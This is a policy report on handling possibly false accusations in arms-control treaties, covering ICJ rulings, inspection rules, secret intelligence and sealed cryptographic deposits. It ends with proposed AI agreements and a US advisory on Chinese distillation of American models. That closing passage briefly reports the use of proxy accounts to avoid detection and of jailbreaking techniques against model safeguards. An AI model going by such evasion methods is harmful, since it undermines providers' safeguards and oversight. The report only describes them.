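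Making the loser pay both sides' costs may discourage bad-faith accusations, but it also discourages people with good claims that they might not be able to prove. In *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, Bebchuk and Chang (1996) found that when claimants cannot be sure of the outcome, neither the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs, nor the British rule, under which the loser pays, leads them to sue only when they should. Claimants bring weak claims if litigation is cheap compared with the amount at stake, and don't bring some good ones if it is expensive. Bebchuk and Chang suggested making costs depend on how weak the losing case turned out to be, so that claimants who narrowly lose pay only their own costs.

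In the United States, a 1983 change to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required judges to punish baseless filings. Critics complained that this particularly discouraged civil-rights plaintiffs, whose claims were often novel and hard to document at the start. A 1993 revision made the punishment optional and gave filers 21 days to withdraw a filing without penalty.

The arms-control clauses already follow some of this advice by allowing a penalty for abuse or a frivolous request, but not for an inspection that merely finds nothing. Under the CTBT, an accuser that considers its concern resolved can also withdraw its request before the council votes, which gives it up to four days to reconsider after hearing the accused's explanation. The comparison with lawsuits is limited, however, because the threat of losing money can offset the attraction of suing for an ordinary claimant,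 who wants money, while a government may want something that no court or council could put a monetary value on.

### Proving bad faith

A penalty depends on whether the accuser acted in bad faith, and the inspectors' report is poor evidence of that. If they find nothing, the accuser may have been honestly mistaken, or the accused may have moved the evidence in time. If they find a violation, the accusation may still have been a pretext.

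Since CTBT inspectors would report only facts, the council would have to infer the accuser's purpose from evidence such as a string of similar requests, a site with no plausible connection to the treaty, or an observer who showed more interest in unrelated equipment than in the alleged breach. This evidence could expose a clumsy harasser, but probably not a careful government that makes a single well-documented request.

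The council's members are governments, and some may be the accuser's allies. The CTBT sets no special majority for penalties, so the general rule for matters of substance would apply. In the text that FAS reproduces, that rule requires two thirds of all 51 members, or 34 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, 49 members can vote, and 16 of them can block a penalty by voting against it or abstaining. If a request failed because only 20 members supported it, those 20 would be unlikely to vote to punish the accuser, and without them the council could not reach 34. A penalty is therefore realistic only if almost no members supported the request.

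Paragraph 67 applies only if the council refused a request "on the basis that" it was frivolous or abusive. But members can withhold their votes for other reasons, and the treaty does not explain how the council would establish why a request failed.

The CWC may be even more lenient to accusers. Neither party may vote on whether to block an inspection, but paragraph 24 lets both take part in the review afterwards, and nothing in Article IX takes away the vote of a party that sits on the council. An accuser on the council could therefore help decide whether it had abused its right to request an inspection. Matters of substance also generally require the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so 14 members can prevent a ruling of abuse. On the 2002 council, the United States and the 15 members most likely to side with it would have been more than enough.

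Under both treaties, the accused could try to take the question to court. But under the CTBT, a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, only if both sides agree, and an accuser in bad faith has good reason to refuse. The council could instead ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, if the UN General Assembly authorised it. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, by contrast, any party to a dispute about the convention can go to the ICJ without the other's agreement, as Ukraine did against Russia in 2022.

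### Ukraine v. Russia

On 24 February 2022 President Putin announced what he called a special military operation in Ukraine. He said its purpose was to protect people who had suffered "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime for eight years", meaning the people of Donetsk and Luhansk in eastern Ukraine, where fighting had begun in 2014. Two days later Ukraine called the accusation a false pretext for aggression and, within hours, took Russia to the ICJ. Drummond, in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide*, notes that the case was unusual. Every earlier applicant under the Genocide Convention had accused the other side of breaking it, usually by committing genocide, whereas Ukraine complained that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide.

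On 16 March, 18 days after Ukraine applied, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately while the case continued. According to Good Authority, the court found Ukraine's argument plausible, and its president, Joan Donoghue, said it had seen no evidence to support the allegation of genocide. Russia kept fighting. The order was legally binding, but only the Security Council could have enforced it, and Russia has a veto there.

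In its judgment of 2 February 2024, the ICJ (2024) considered two claims by Ukraine. The first sought a declaration that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine was responsible for genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk. The second was that Russia had broken the Genocide Convention by using a false accusation to justify its invasion and its recognition of two breakaway "republics". The court let the first claim proceed. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, it voted twelve to four to uphold Russia's objection that the court had no jurisdiction over the second.

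The court's reasoning on the second claim matters for any treaty meant to restrain false accusations. It held that even if Russia had accused Ukraine in bad faith, this would not break the articles Ukraine relied on, because those articles oblige states to prevent and punish genocide and do not regulate false claims of it. Good faith governs how a state carries out its obligations, but it "is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". If a state invokes a treaty abusively, its arguments based on that treaty will fail, but it has not necessarily broken the treaty. If the invasion was illegal, it broke the separate rules on the use of force, over which the court had no jurisdiction in this case.

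Most of the more than 30 states that intervened in the case had argued the opposite, that a state violates its duty to prevent genocide when it uses that duty as a cover for aggression. The court's reading is easier to reconcile with the text, though theirs has some appeal because without it a state can misuse the convention and never answer for it under the convention. Treaty drafters can close that gap by writing in an explicit duty against such misuse. The CWC and the CTBT already do this for inspection requests, so an accuser that abused its right to request one would break a specific obligation. Those clauses would not cover a false accusation made in a speech.

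Russia also argued that Ukraine's lawsuit was itself an abuse of process, because Ukraine had changed its claims, had waited until 2022 to sue over a dispute that began in 2014, and had rallied friendly states to intervene. The court rejected all three arguments. It required "clear evidence" of abuse, and on the timing it repeated an earlier ruling that it cannot concern itself with the political motives that lead a state to sue. This suggests that even independent judges are reluctant to rule on motive. The episode also shows that an accused state can use any penalty for abuse to make a counter-accusation, as a real violator facing inspection would quickly do by calling the request abusive.

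### A declaration of innocence

Ukraine's remaining request is for a ruling on its own conduct. This declaratory judgment would settle the legal question and bind both parties, so neither could reopen it, but it would not find Russia responsible for anything or order it to pay. The ruling depends on whether there is credible evidence of genocide, so the court would not have to establish why Russia made the accusation.

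Russia objected that the court had never accepted such a "reverse compliance request". It also argued that a state could use one to be cleared on incomplete evidence, then rely on that ruling when better evidence appeared. The objection is serious because a violator that expected exposure would benefit from going to court early. The judges replied that the convention lets "any of the parties to the dispute" bring a case, which includes the accused, and that finding facts is a normal part of their work. They acknowledged that their ruling might bar some future claims but did not consider this a reason to refuse. However, they relied on the special circumstances of the case, in which one state had attacked another with the stated aim of stopping genocide, so the court may not accept a similar request from a state that has been accused but not attacked.

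Russia, the accuser, later widened the case by filing counter-claims in November 2024, according to the ICJ's *Counter-claims made by the Russian Federation* (2025). Russia accuses Ukraine of committing and inciting genocide, failing to prevent it, and failing to investigate and punish those responsible. The court admitted all eight counter-claims on 5 December 2025 by eleven votes to four.

*ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case* (Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2026) criticises the result as lopsided because the court can now rule on whether Ukraine is responsible for violating the convention, but not on whether Russia is. The majority saw the two sides' claims as directly connected, since both concern the same region, period and alleged conduct under the same treaty. Donets and colleagues reply that this overlooks what each side is asking for, because Ukraine wants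 only a clarification while Russia wants findings of breach. Several dissenting judges had similar doubts. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic goes further and presents the order as an example of legal procedure being twisted to punish a victim.

Foysal (2026), in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, thinks that Russia has made its own position harder by bringing counter-claims. Before it did, Ukraine had to show that there was no credible evidence that it had committed genocide, without knowing what evidence Russia had relied on. Now Russia has to prove its counter-claims with "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, and Ukraine gets a year to study and answer Russia's material. Foysal sees one danger for Ukraine. The court could find that Ukraine did not commit genocide but that some credible evidence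 of it exists. Russia would then lose its counter-claims, but Ukraine would not get the declaration it wants.

Foysal's argument about the burden of proof is persuasive. The order is less one-sided than its critics suggest, because an accuser that must put its evidence before a court is in a much weaker position than one that only has to give speeches. But he goes too far in suggesting that if Russia failed to meet that burden, this would imply that the invasion was illegal. Russia also told the UN that it was acting in self-defence, and a ruling on genocide would not decide that claim.

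Delay is the bigger weakness. In late 2026 the case is still in written arguments. Ukrinform's *Genocide case* gives the deadlines as 7 December 2026 for Ukraine and 7 December 2027 for Russia, so a final judgment looks very unlikely before 2028, at least six years after the invasion. A declaration would come too late to prevent the war that the accusation helped to justify, though it could still affect how other governments treat Russia's claims.

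Arms-control treaties have a faster but weaker version of this remedy. Article IX(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a suspected state ask the Executive Council to clarify the situation. The council can also decide after a challenge inspection that no breach occurred. But a clean result at one site does not rule out a secret programme at another, so no inspection can fully support a declaration covering the accused state's whole territory. Ukraine's case is easier to decide in this respect because it concerns events in a particular region over a particular period.

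### Early dismissal in investment arbitration

Another way to protect the accused is to reject a hopeless claim before it becomes expensive. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where foreign investors bring claims against governments, has allowed this since 2006. A government can object at the outset that a claim is "manifestly without legal merit", and if the arbitrators agree, they dismiss it without a full hearing.

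The original rule gave the government 30 days from the formation of the tribunal to object. ICSID's 2022 rules allow 45 days and require the arbitrators to decide within 60 days of the last submission on the objection. The 2022 rules also require the investor to pay the government's reasonable costs if the tribunal dismisses the whole case on such an objection, unless special circumstances justify a different order.

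Arbitrators have set a high standard for these objections. In *Trans-Global Petroleum v. Jordan*, the first decision under the rule, in 2008, the tribunal held that a government must establish its objection "clearly and obviously, with relative ease and despatch". It dismissed one of the company's three claims and let the other two continue. Tribunals first dismissed entire cases in 2010. One dismissed a claim against Ukraine over poultry sales, holding that the sales were ordinary trade and not an investment. Another dismissed a claim against Grenada that would have reopened points an earlier tribunal had decided. Complete dismissals have remained a small minority of outcomes, so the rule removes plainly hopeless claims without blocking difficult ones.

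Two features of this system are worth copying. Independent arbitrators decide the cases and must give written reasons, whereas a treaty council consists of governments that can abstain without explanation. The arbitrators can also judge a claim without deciding why the investor brought it, which avoids the problem of proving bad faith. A small standing panel could judge inspection requests in the same way and reject those that plainly concern something outside the treaty.

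An early screening like the one ICSID tribunals use would catch few of the most harmful accusations. At this stage, the tribunals usually assume that the investor's facts are true, unless they are plainly incredible, and ask whether the claim could succeed in law. An accusation that a state runs a secret nerve-agent factory would pass that test because such a factory would be illegal if it existed. It would pass even if the accusing government had invented the factory, provided the story was believable. To stop a false accusation like this, the panel would need to examine the evidence behind it, which the accuser may be unwilling to show.

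## Accusations that rest on secret evidence

An accuser may have an honest reason to withhold its evidence. A satellite photograph reveals how much detail the satellite can record. Speakers who see a transcript of their telephone call can change telephones, and releasing a document that only six officials held could get one of them killed. Once the accuser reveals how it detected a violation, that violator and others can hide better. But if the accuser withholds its evidence, other states cannot tell whether it has any.

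Withholding evidence is only a weak sign of bad faith if honest accusers do it too. Suppose half of all accusers are honest, dishonest ones always withhold their evidence, and honest ones withhold it 80 per cent of the time to protect a source. Among accusers who withhold evidence, 44 per cent would still be honest. If honest accusers had a safe way to show their evidence and withheld it only 20 per cent of the time, that share would fall to 17 per cent. Withholding evidence would therefore be more suspicious if a safe channel existed. Without one, outsiders can infer very little about an official's good faith when he declines to discuss his intelligence, as an American official did over China in February 2026.

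### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this problem the disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they explain that a government faces it only if two conditions hold. Exposing a violation must bring it some political gain (an "incrimination benefit"), because otherwise the government would stay silent. Publishing the evidence must also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government (an "adaptation cost"), because otherwise it would publish.

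During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs taken by drones. Serbian leaders then knew they were being watched, and had the mass graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. Publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 also had a drawback for the United States. An American intelligence memorandum of March 1963, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, warned that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was hiding a nuclear weapons programme but kept them secret, although officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act.

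One remedy is to remove the sensitive details and publish only the conclusion, a practice intelligence services call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson argue that this tends to fail because investigators need the details to check the claim and look for more evidence. They add that other governments discount an accuser's unsupported claim because the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. Showing the raw evidence to close allies does not help much either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with it, but may need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

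Carnegie and Carson propose that the accuser give its evidence to a few officials at an international organisation, who would store it securely. The organisation's experts would compare it with what they know from other sources, and the organisation would then publish a conclusion without the sensitive details.

An accuser may be willing to share secret evidence with the organisation even if it might leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accuser would gain 10 from proving its case in public but lose 15 if its source were exposed. Public proof would expose the source, so the accuser stays silent. If it can go to the organisation instead, it might gain only 8, because some governments would still want to see the evidence for themselves. With a 20 per cent chance of a leak, the expected loss is 3, so sharing is worthwhile, and it remains so until the chance of a leak reaches about 53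 per cent. But if the source is a person whose life the accuser values at 100, a leak chance of more than 8 per cent is enough to keep it silent.

This fits what officials told Carnegie and Carson. One said that member states expect a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Member states use the systems anyway, because most governments cannot get in.

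### How well the theory holds up

Carnegie and Carson gathered data on how 106 international organisations treat sensitive information, according to a review in Ethics & International Affairs, *Briefly Noted* (2021). They report that almost half have a process for keeping it confidential. They then compare what happened before and after particular organisations gained or lost one.

The test closest to arms control concerns the IAEA, which began accepting intelligence from member states about other members in the early 1990s, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) used new data on this intelligence and found that protecting it better led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia provides similar evidence. The United States had helped fund the tribunal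 but withheld intelligence on senior leaders. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, the United States shared some of this intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

The finding that states share more with a body that can keep secrets is easy to believe, but the finding about suspected facilities is less secure. The IAEA changed its methods just as the Cold War ended and inspectors gained satellite images and much better ways of testing samples, any of which could have discouraged violators. Carnegie and Carson observe that organisations usually adopt such reforms after a political shock, which changes other things too. Intelligence sharing is also hard to count, since much of it is meant to stay secret.

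Another objection is that sharing intelligence confidentially gives power to the states that supply it. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, and the review notes that this has led the agency to look harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally. Carnegie and Carson accept this and describe it as a form of influence. They had already argued that governments choose which violations to expose. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* gives a less selfish reason for this choice, which is that publicity can weaken a rule by revealing how many states break it. An organisation that receives only true accusations could therefore still treat countries very unequally.

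The theory is mainly about honest governments that have information but are afraid to share it, and it is less useful against dishonest ones. Confidentiality also protects forged documents by keeping them from the accused, who is often best placed to spot a forgery. Detecting one then depends on how well the organisation's own staff can test the material.

### Satellite images of North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, as Fischer (1997) notes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. It took more than six years. When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, the North Koreans let them wipe surfaces for samples. A former agency official interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series from the American national laboratory PNNL, said the North Koreans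 did not realise how much the agency could now learn from these samples. North Korea had admitted to separating a few grams of plutonium, but the isotopes in the product did not match those in the waste, a mismatch that Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, compared to two gloves that do not fit.

American intelligence had found two sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to visit them, and North Korea refused. In February 1993, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, Blix invoked a special inspection, a procedure that had been in safeguards agreements for years. The former official recalls that nobody had been using the procedure, because asking for a special inspection implied suspicion.

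The agency then showed the Board satellite images from an intelligence service, which it had never done before. The images showed the waste site as it first looked, and later covered with earth, grass and trees. The agency could also compare the site with one it knew in Iraq, since Russia had supplied both. The Board approved the request.

The images were persuasive partly because the agency did not have to rely on them alone. Its own samples had already shown that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, and the images suggested where to look. The images could not show what was under the trees, but a series taken over time recorded someone disguising the site, which was harder to explain away than a single picture.

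Inspectors never found out, because North Korea still refused to let them in and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records that the Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. A week later the IAEA offered to protect any military aspects of the two sites during a visit, but North Korea did not answer. Showing the Board secret evidence had persuaded it, but the agency still had no way to make North Korea admit inspectors.

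### The forged Niger documents

In September 2002 the British government claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. In October 2002 an Italian journalist had given the US embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record a sale of uranium by Niger. The IAEA asked the United States for its evidence in December and received the papers in early February, with a warning that the Americans could not confirm the reports.

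Agency staff found the mistakes with little more than an internet search. A letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Another cited a 1965 constitution that Niger had long since replaced. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic".

These mistakes were in names and dates, the kind of detail that scrubbing removes. If Washington had handed over only a summary, the agency could have looked for signs of a sale but could not have shown that the papers were forged. The delay is also hard to justify as a way to protect a source, since the papers had come from a journalist rather than a spy.

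The exposure earned the agency considerable credit. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, counts ElBaradei's rejection of the intelligence on Iraq among the reasons he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. But the exposure did not prevent the war, which began 13 days after he spoke, or end the accusation. Britain maintained that its claim rested on other intelligence, which it did not publish, and an official British inquiry accepted this in 2004. Britain may have been right, but outsiders could not check this other intelligence.

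### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA a collection of Iranian documents, reportedly from a laptop computer. The documents described work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile, apparently so that it could carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called this work the "alleged studies" and later received related material from other governments.

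The agency wanted Iran to respond to the documents, but the governments that supplied them had limited what it could share. In May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and lacked permission to give Iran copies. It had been allowed to see some of the documents but not to keep them. It showed Iran what it could and described other parts. Iran replied that the documents were forgeries, that anyone can alter an electronic file, and that it could not answer accusations without seeing the originals. It conceded that some of the facts were correct but said the work had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. ElBaradei asked the suppliers several times to let the agency share more.

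Iran had a fair complaint about the procedure. The Niger forgery was detected because someone could study the papers at leisure, and a government that sees a page only briefly on a screen cannot check it that way. The restriction also gave Iran an excuse for answering very little, whether or not it had anything to hide.

The substantive case against Iran grew stronger. In 2011 the agency, now under Yukiya Amano, said that more than ten governments had given it information, which it compared with its own findings and judged credible overall. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some of this had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. Agreement among several sources is stronger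 evidence than a single source if they are independent, but outsiders could not easily judge whether these were, because the governments may have been passing on the same original.

The agency's use of intelligence also made other members uneasy. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats mocked its "information-driven" inspections as "intelligence-driven". They feared that bad information would give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. Iran's ambassador said the real aim was to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

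A leak in November 2012 seemed to prove the critics right. The Associated Press published a page of calculations of the power of a nuclear explosion, and said that officials from a country critical of Iran had supplied it to strengthen their case. Hibbs thinks the agency had probably already seen the page and debated whether it was genuine. He adds that the page could not support the accusation, because too little was known about it. The confidential channel did not stop someone who wanted publicity from also going to the press, and any government that gives an organisation evidence in confidence can do the same.

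### Inspectors used as spies in Iraq

Intelligence can also pass the wrong way, from inspectors to governments. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it staff and gave it intelligence, including photographs from American U-2 aircraft. Because Iraq hid weapons and documents and moved them ahead of inspections, UNSCOM also began intercepting Iraqi communications, with technical help from the United States and others.

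In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this arrangement to spy for its own purposes. They said American intelligence services had hidden listening equipment in the monitoring system without telling UNSCOM's leaders, and had collected Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as a senior inspector in August 1998, made similar accusations.

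American officials replied that their help had served the inspections. The defence had some basis, because the Iraqi units that concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to them would learn about both the concealment and his security. But the same information was useful for choosing targets, and those units were among the targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies, now had evidence for at least part of the charge, and UNSCOM never returned.

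In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, which Blix led. Its inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Blix also insisted that governments could give his inspectors tips but would get no intelligence in exchange.

The rule removes an accuser's strongest reason to abuse an inspection, though it cannot stop an individual inspector from talking to a former employer. It also makes it harder for an intelligence service to correct a bad source or improve its next tip, because the service is not told what inspectors found. In practice, though, a government still learns something when the inspectors publish their report.

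In the months before the 2003 Iraq war, governments' certainty about their intelligence was a poor guide to whether it was right. UNMOVIC tested a good deal of the intelligence it received. Blix later said that his inspectors had gone to many sites that governments had suggested and found something at only three, none of it a weapon of mass destruction.

### How courts and sanctions committees handle closed evidence

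Courts have dealt with secret evidence for longer than arms inspectors have, usually when a government wants to deport or restrict a suspected terrorist. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had given a Sikh activist, Karamjit Singh Chahal, no proper way to challenge the secret case for deporting him. Britain responded in 1997 by introducing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the closed evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. Once they have seen it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission.

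A special advocate can point out contradictions or show that a document does not support the conclusion drawn from it. But the accused may be the only one who knows he was in another city on the day in question, and the advocate cannot ask him. For this reason, the European court ruled in 2009 that the accused must be told enough about the accusations to give the advocate effective instructions. Britain's highest court applied this ruling to control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government then had to disclose a summary of the essential case, often called the gist, or stop relying on the evidence. In some cases it dropped the order to protect the source.

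In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself. The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN, let him comment on it, and froze his assets again.

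The court ruled for Kadi a second time in July 2013. It held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a sufficiently solid basis in fact, and that the authorities must supply the evidence if the listed person disputes the reasons. Judges may look at material kept secret from that person and decide for themselves whether the secrecy is justified. If the authorities will not show the material even to the judges, the court decides the case without it. Most of the reasons for listing Kadi were detailed enough, but the EU had no evidence to support them because it had relied on the UN committee.

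This ruling deals well with an accuser that refuses to show its evidence to anyone. Judges give no weight to evidence they cannot see, but they do not force the accuser to disclose it or treat the refusal as proof of a lie. The drawback is that a dangerous person may go free because the evidence came from a foreign service that would not share it.

The UN had meanwhile created its own remedy. Since 2010 an independent Ombudsperson has examined requests from people and organisations to be removed from the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, puts the case to the petitioner, and assesses whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

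Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep the name on the list, or one member refers the case to the Security Council. By the early 2020s, more than fifty people and more than two dozen organisations had been removed through this process, and most decided petitions had succeeded. The committee had never overruled a recommendation to delist. Kadi came off the list through the same process in October 2012, before his final victory in court.

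The record suggests that secret accusations often fail when someone independent examines them, although petitioners with good cases are presumably more likely to apply. Some petitioners may have deserved their listing originally but changed since. The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to show classified material and depends on voluntary arrangements, which more than a dozen governments have made. But a government that withholds its evidence risks losing the case, so it has a reason to cooperate.

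A treaty council would find this harder to copy. The Ombudsperson can work for months because sanctions can continue in the meantime, but a suspected violator may be moving its equipment by the end of the week.

### Five ways to use secret evidence

A treaty could draw on these cases in several ways, each of which would convince a different audience.

| Device | What it can prove | To whom | How someone could game it |
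|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the head of the secretariat alone | That the evidence exists and looks serious to an experienced outsider | The head, and anyone who trusts the head | The accuser shows only the helpful parts, or governments put pressure on the head |
| A panel with security clearance | That the evidence survived questioning by several experts | States that trust the panel's members | The accuser influences who gets clearance |
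| A summary for the accused | That the accused had a chance to answer | The accused and the council | The accuser keeps it vague, or the accused uses it to find the source |
| Intelligence as a lead only | Whatever the inspectors find for themselves | Everyone who trusts the inspectors | The accused clears the site, or the accuser sends inspectors where it wants to look |
| A sealed deposit | That a file existed on a certain date and has not changed | Anyone, once the accuser opens it | The accuser deposits a forgery, or many files, and opens only the best one |

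Showing the evidence to the head alone is quick and carries the smallest risk of a leak. But one person can rarely judge a satellite image, a chemical analysis and an intercepted conversation equally well, and would have to take much of the file on trust. ElBaradei's staff found the flaws in the Niger papers because he could pass the papers on to them. Hibbs thinks the IAEA's credibility in such cases ultimately depends on its Director General, which makes the post a target. The OPCW's first Director-General was dismissed in 2002.

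A panel can include expertise that a single official lacks, and its members can argue with one another. But a national security clearance shows only that one government trusts a panel member, which gives that government's rivals little reason to do the same. The treaty could instead establish a standing list of experts who swear secrecy to the organisation, and let the accuser and the accused each strike a few names before the panel meets. The accuser would then have to show its evidence to people it had not chosen, which would sometimes deter it from making the accusation.

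Even a good panel can examine only the evidence the accuser provides. Hibbs notes that a government usually degrades its photographs before it gives them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. A panel should be able to ask for the sharper version or question the analyst who wrote the report, and to say publicly if the accuser refuses. It could also report how many independent sources supported the claim, without naming them.

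A gist, as used in British courts, would give the accused something to answer. In an arms-control case, it might include the type of activity, the approximate place and period, and the rule allegedly broken. A summary as vague as "prohibited activity in the north" leaves an innocent state with nothing to refute, but one that gives the exact date of a meeting may identify whoever reported it. Someone other than the accuser should therefore judge whether the summary is good enough, and the cleared panel would be the natural choice. The accused could receive the summary when the inspectors reach the border, since receiving it a month earlier would help a violator remove evidence.

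Treating intelligence only as a lead for inspectors to check avoids most arguments about whether to believe it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence agencies and international inspectors complementary, because agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity and inspectors have the legitimacy to check them on site. A forged tip then wastes the inspectors' time but does not establish a violation, and if they find a hidden plant, the source of the tip no longer matters much.

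This works only if the inspectors can get in. Several governments had briefed the IAEA since the early 1990s about possible secret nuclear work in Iran, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), but inspectors needed Iran's cooperation to visit the sites. A strict rule that only open findings count would also reward a state for refusing access, as North Korea did, so the council would have to treat an unexplained refusal as a breach in itself. An accuser could also use tips to send inspectors to places it wants to know about. UNMOVIC's one-way rule reduces this risk, as would a limit on how many sites one government can name before the inspectors confirm at least one of its tips.

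The sealed deposit is this report's own suggestion. No arms-control treaty is known to provide for one, although researchers have proposed something similar for states' declarations about their own warheads. It relies on a standard cryptographic tool called a commitment. A computer program reduces a file of any length to a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work out the file from the string. The accuser gives the string to the secretariat when it makes the accusation and keeps the file. Years later, when the source is safe, it hands over the file. Anyone can then run the same program on the file and check that it produces the same string, which shows that the file hasn't changed since the accusation.

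The accuser has to add a long random number to the file before making the string. Otherwise the accused could guess the contents. If the file held only the name of a site, for example, the accused could compute the string for each of its own sites and see which one matched. The accuser could also make a separate string for each page, to be able to reveal the harmless pages later without the rest.

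A deposit proves that the file existed on the date of the accusation and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. The forged Niger papers would have passed this test. In the Iranian case, a deposit in 2005 could have answered the suspicion that someone had edited the documents after hearing Iran's replies, but not the charge that someone had invented them beforehand.

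Depositing the evidence file could still help establish what the accuser knew when it spoke, which councils find very hard to determine. A government that turns out to have had almost nothing will be tempted to improve the file afterwards, and a deposit would prevent that. Officials might also make more careful claims if they expected others to compare their words with the file one day. But that day might come long after they had left office, so the deterrent would probably be modest.

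An accuser could cheat by making several deposits. If it deposited ten files, each against a different site and with an independent one-in-ten chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 65 per cent. It could then open only that file and look well informed. The secretariat should therefore number every deposit, tie each one to a particular accusation and publish the total. It should also set a date by which the accuser must open the file, at least to a cleared panel. The accuser could get an extension once or twice if the panel agreed that the source was still in danger. If the file was still unopened after that, the council could treat the accusation as if it had never had any evidence behind it.

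## What proposed AI agreements say about accusations

No AI agreement in force in late 2026 appears to give one state a formal way to accuse another of breaking it. Detailed procedures exist only in proposals.

The United States and China have come closest to an arrangement of their own. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were still setting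 up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The planned US-China AI incident channel is meant for warnings, but a warning can easily be an accusation too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely trigger for its use would be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network and China noticed first, its message to Washington would be a complaint about American conduct. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Until then, a government could honestly deny an incident because its companies had not told it what happened.

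### The accusation over copied models

The United States has already made one detailed accusation against China about AI. It concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

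The accusation had become more specific over the year. In February the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints, according to Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (2026). In April a White House memo said that the government "has information indicating" such campaigns, as Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026) reported. The memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts used to avoid detection, and jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that exposed proprietary information. It also said the government would explore ways to hold those responsible to account. The September advisory described what each company had taken and why. It also listed signs of distillation, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning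 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises. They include accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in coordination.

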